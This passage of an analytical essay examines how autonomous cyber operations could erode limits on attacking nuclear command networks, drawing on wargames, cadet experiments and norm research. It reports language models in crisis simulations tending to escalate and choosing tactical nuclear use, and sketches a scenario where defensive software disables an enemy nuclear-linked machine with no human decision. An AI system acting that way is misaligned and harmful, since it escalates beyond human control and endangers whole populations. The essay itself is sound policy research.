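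| Use it or lose it | Bombers that an enemy could destroy on the ground | Defensive software may find and close a way in much sooner |
| Small steps | Germany's exemptions for its submarines | More steps in less time, including some that no person chose |
| Misread accidents | The stray bombs on London in 1940 | The owner may not know what its software did, or why |
| Third parties | The teenagers of 1998 | A small group can run an attack that looks like the work of a state |

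The need to act quickly comes closest to being a pressure unique to AI, because it leaves less time for human approval, which most of the proposed limits protect. But designers of naval air defences faced the same problem in the 1960s.

### How hacking could lead to nuclear use

These pressures would be most dangerous inside a nuclear command network. Acton is concerned with inadvertent escalation to nuclear use, in which one state does something it considers fairly minor and its rival concludes that its own nuclear weapons are in danger. The rival might then use a few of them to frighten the other side into stopping. It might instead issue threats or scatter its mobile missiles, which would make nuclear use more likely later.

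A state can escalate even if it is confident that its weapons would survive. In Acton's example, the United States is at war with Russia, and American officials wrongly believe that Russia is hacking their early-warning system. They might infer that Russia wants to blind American missile defences before a nuclear strike. When Acton wrote, American policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on early-warning systems.

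He describes three ways in which hacking could lead a state to this kind of mistake. In the simplest, B mistakes spying for an attack. B finds a program in its launch network, and its engineers need to take the program apart to learn what it does, which may take longer than the crisis allows. Even if they establish that it only copies files, the flaw that let it in could still let in something destructive, and the files might help A find B's mobile missiles. B has also learned for certain that some of its defences failed, whereas a satellite passing overhead doesn't prove to a state that its camouflage has failed. B could therefore fear an attack even if it knew that A was only spying.

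A program can also spread into nuclear systems from conventional ones. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so its nuclear and conventional networks may well connect somewhere. The United States uses some of the same communications and warning systems for both purposes. If A attacked only B's conventional air defences, its program could still copy itself into the networks B uses for nuclear war. Military planners can often estimate how far a bomb might miss its target, but they seldom know an enemy's network well enough to estimate where a program might spread. They can't test the program there either, because B would repair the flaw it exploits as soon as B noticed the test.

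Finally, B could blame the wrong state. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to be inside American nuclear networks, so an intruder found during a crisis with one of them might belong to another.

Acton adds that a state could suspect a cyberattack when none has happened. A well-made attack might stay hidden until a launch order failed, so a state that fears one can't be reassured by finding no evidence. If an ageing part breaks down, the operators may blame hackers, particularly if they would otherwise be blamed themselves.

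The way a state builds its networks partly determines how likely these mistakes are. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that a network with a few central hubs tempts an enemy to attack deliberately, because destroying a hub could disable the whole system. Complexity and links with conventional forces make inadvertent and accidental use more likely. She thinks the most dangerous attacks undermine trust in data. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, she recalls her first job as a young officer in South Korea, watching a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. When a track appeared, an experienced colleague could tell her which sensor tended to malfunction at that hour. Systems now combine data from so many sensors that she doubts she could discount one source this way, and she thinks she would have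 to believe everything on the screen or nothing.

Acton recommends that only heads of government be allowed to approve operations against another state's nuclear networks, including those that also serve conventional forces. This rule would work for a program that stays where its operators send it. But if the software chooses its own route, a president might never be asked to approve the operation, because nobody would know in advance that the software would enter a nuclear network.

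No cyber operation has yet led a state to use nuclear weapons. Schneider complains that much of the writing on the subject rests on guesses about what hackers can do and how leaders would respond. Experiments can at least test the guesses about leaders' responses.

### What makes players hold back

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) report a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear rival. In the first scenario, the rival incited an uprising and seized a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

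The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had an exploit, a way into the rival's nuclear command system that would probably stop the rival from launching for a while. Teams in the second learned that the rival had such an exploit against them. The third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
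|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability struck first, although many theorists would have expected them to do so before they lost the ability to launch. Of the players in that group, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that the vulnerability made them more restrained about using nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. No team in any group used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9 per cent did in the second, even though the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

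Losing a machine also seems to provoke people less than losing a crew. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which national security professionals responded to the loss of an aircraft. Players who had lost a drone generally retaliated less forcefully than those who had lost a crewed aircraft. Trump showed similar restraint after Iran shot down a US drone in 2019. This suggests that uncrewed systems can make it easier for leaders not to retaliate. But leaders may also send drones where they would not risk a pilot, which could make incidents more frequent. The games involved few groups, and because they concerned physical aircraft, they are only indirect evidence about software in a network.

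### What makes them go further

In the cyber-nuclear game, teams escalated more out of confidence than out of fear. Teams with an exploit were more likely to put nuclear forces on alert, and only they used nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the rival's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the exploit alone, nineteen combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and four planned only other attacks. Just over 30 per cent of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans anyway.

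The handouts described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words, with the same uncertainties. Players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability, and many thought using an exploit was less likely to escalate the conflict than other options. They largely kept to the older limit on using nuclear weapons but were quick to hack nuclear command systems, and the researchers conclude that a norm against such hacking may be difficult to reach.

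Some vulnerable teams also protected themselves by delegating the decision to launch nuclear weapons to lower commanders or planning to automate it, and a few wanted the rival to know. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, which meant a hacker could have started a nuclear war.

Teams in the game wrote plans but did not face an opponent who responded to them, so the game can't show how a crisis develops. The exploit was deliberately more powerful than most real ones would be. At most about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be due to chance. The game also did not compare a person's cyberattack with an autonomous one.

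*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which players switched their systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The report also suggests that machines will be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to calm things down. One exploratory game can show that such a sequence is possible but not how often it would happen. It does expose a problem for any limit based on human control. If removing the human looks like a convincing threat, a state has a reason to do it early in a crisis, when it may only want to bargain.

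Deniable attacks produced a more mixed response in an experiment with 735 cadets at the US Military Academy, reported in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026). Each cadet read about an attack on American forces in Somalia that caused 12 casualties, four soldiers and eight civilians. The experiment randomly varied whether it was an armed attack or a cyberattack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. The cadets then chose one response from options ranging from doing nothing to an armed attack on a state.

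Escalation here meant moving to a more open kind of action, such as answering a cyberattack with armed force or answering a proxy's attack by attacking the proxy's sponsor. After cyberattacks, 40.7 per cent of cadets escalated, compared with 5 per cent after armed attacks. But they seldom chose the most extreme response. An armed attack on Iran was the choice of 27 per cent when the Iranian army had attacked and 7 per cent when an Iranian-sponsored group had.

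Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted escalation. A cadet responding to an armed attack by the Iranian army was already at the top of the list and could not go higher. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem and compare the results with random choice. After a cyberattack by the Iranian-sponsored group, cadets escalated 54 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent expected by chance. After an armed attack by the same group, they escalated 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent expected by chance. The pattern is therefore real, though smaller than the headline figures suggest.

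About a third of cadets responded to a cyberattack with armed force, so the firebreak between hacking and physical attack slowed escalation without reliably stopping it. Presidents may not respond as cadets did, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to reply. If leaders did respond similarly, A would be unwise to assume that a deniable operation carries no risk. B would probably respond with something slightly stronger, which is how a series of small steps leads to faster escalation.

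### Crises played by language models

Researchers can also have language models play the leaders, which is much cheaper than assembling hundreds of people. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, including Schneider, had models run eight imaginary nations that chose actions from a menu. All five models they tested tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and on rare occasions they chose a nuclear attack. Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study of newer models in 2026. Tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, came into use in 95 per cent of his simulations, according to League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

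League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected the same in their game about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. Instead, the models held some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. The researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

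Researchers offer three competing explanations for the models' tendency to escalate. Payne attributes it to the models themselves. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the text that developers train them on, which contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the goals set by the game. Their players also described moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, and they ran each version too few times to tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, changing the goals and the use of a menu separately.

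This uncertainty matters to a government that asks such a system for advice. If League and Dawson are right, the answer in a crisis could depend heavily on whether an officer, writing under pressure, asks how to end a dispute or how to win it. If the cause lies in training, careful wording may not help much. Asking the same model again would not be an independent check, because its answers would have the same bias each time. A model may also repeat history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened.

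None of this shows how states would behave. In these simulations, no real cities were at risk, no ministers could overrule the models, and nobody had to decide whether to trust their advice. The gap between Payne's 95 per cent and the 9 per cent of human teams in the cyber-nuclear game doesn't measure how much more aggressive models are than people, because the scenarios, choices and rules were different.

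### From first alert to breach

The following crisis combines the six pressures. A and B are in their standoff over the strait, and both observe the narrowest of the cyber limits, which bars software from attacking the other side's nuclear command networks without a person's approval. The times are invented.

| Time | What happens | Pressure | Where restraint could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks earlier | B's ministers allow defensive software to disable the source of an intrusion if the duty officer does not answer within a minute | Pre-delegation | The permission could lapse when a crisis starts unless ministers renew it |
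| 06:00 | A's software, sent to spy on B's air defences, copies itself into a connected missile-warning network, where B finds it | Misread accident | A could tell B where the program went and when it will stop |
| 07:30 | An old part fails and B loses a satellite feed; operators blame the intruder, and B scatters its mobile missiles | Misread accident | B could check the part before moving anything |
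| 08:30 | B starts cleaning its networks, and A's specialists warn that A will lose its access to B's launch network | Use it or lose it | A's president could accept the loss |
| 09:00 | An officer in A approves disabling a maintenance server beside the launch network; B says nothing, and the officer approves a second | Small steps | B could protest privately about the first server |
| 10:30 | Criminals working through hijacked machines in A shut down a power station near a missile base, and B blames A | Third party | B could wait for its investigators, or ask A for its records |
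| 10:45 | B's officers say that intruders move faster than they can approve replies, so ministers cut the waiting time to five seconds | Speed | Ministers could confine automatic replies to B's own networks |
| 10:52 | B's software traces the spying program to a machine in A, gets no answer for five seconds and disables the machine, which also carries orders to A's nuclear forces | Breach | B could admit what happened and switch the software off |

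B has broken the limit, although nobody in B decided to attack A's nuclear forces. A has not, because its officer approved the attacks on both servers and its program in the warning network was only reading data. But B can't see that an officer approved the attacks. It looks to B as if A has been attacking B's nuclear command since six in the morning, and B will sincerely say that A broke the limit first.

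Restraint gets harder as the morning goes on. At 06:00, A would lose little by explaining itself, beyond having to admit that it was spying. By 10:30, an explanation would work only if B believed A about the power station after four and a half hours of apparent lies. The two decisions about automatic replies matter most, because without them the same events would have ended with a person in B deciding what to do.

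A sequence of events this long is less likely than it feels when told as a story. If each of the seven steps before the breach had a 50% chance of happening, all seven would happen in only 1 of every 128 such crises. If each had an 80% chance, all seven would happen in about one in five. But the steps affect each other, so once B has found an intruder, it is more likely to misread the broken part and to blame A for the power station. Not every step is necessary either, since B's software could have hit the same machine without the criminals.

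### Caution, and recovery after a breach

There is some historical reason to expect leaders to stop partway. Schneider told Texas National Security Review that very few wars have begun through inadvertent or accidental escalation, and that deliberate escalation has been more common. She says she once expected uncertainty to be the main danger in cyberspace, but in her games it slowed players down. Lindsay stresses that it is hard to get remote access to a nuclear command network and control it secretly, so A's leaders would have good reason to doubt a promise that such an operation would work.

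Fear of the unknown could therefore strengthen a limit. A president who doesn't know what an autonomous program would do inside a nuclear network has a reason to keep it out. In the first scenario of the cyber-nuclear game, most teams with an exploit did not use it. Some were saving it for later, but others feared retaliation or unintended effects.

Better technology may remove this kind of caution. If an AI system predicts with high confidence that the operation will succeed, the president loses the doubt that protected the limit, even if the prediction is unsound. Schneider suspects that current AI tools encourage misplaced certainty because developers build them to make users feel confident. She offers this as a subject for future research, and nobody has tested it in a nuclear crisis.

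A limit can also survive being broken. To study how well a norm withstands challenges, the German political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann look at how states react to violations as well as how often violations happen. They also distinguish disputes over whether a norm applies to a particular case from disputes over whether it is valid at all. States can argue about how to apply a norm while still accepting it, and the argument may make the norm clearer. Widespread rejection of the norm itself does much more harm.

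B's explanation of the breach in the strait can affect whether the limit survives. If B calls the attack a malfunction and apologises, it confirms that the limit exists. If B says the limit never covered defensive software, it starts a dispute about scope that the two states might settle. If B says that requiring human approval is no longer practical for any modern army, it rejects the limit itself, and A has little reason to keep observing it.

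The norm against chemical weapons recovered only partly after the Syrian government violated it. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, Syria denied responsibility but joined the treaty banning chemical weapons under international pressure. It used sarin again in 2017, and the United States responded with conventional missiles. Condemnation did not stop Syria, but other armies did not take its conduct as permission to treat sarin as an ordinary weapon. By contrast, the limits on bombing and submarine warfare broke down in the Second World War, when each side answered the other's breaches with its own.

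This is more hopeful than Schelling's view that the main inhibition against nuclear weapons might disappear with their first use. But a young, unwritten limit has less protection than the ban on gas. Other states can hardly condemn the breach of a rule they don't know about, and they may not learn of the breach. A's best reply to B might be to denounce the attack publicly and keep its own software out of B's nuclear networks. But to denounce the attack, A would have to admit that it was running a spying operation from a machine that also served its nuclear forces.
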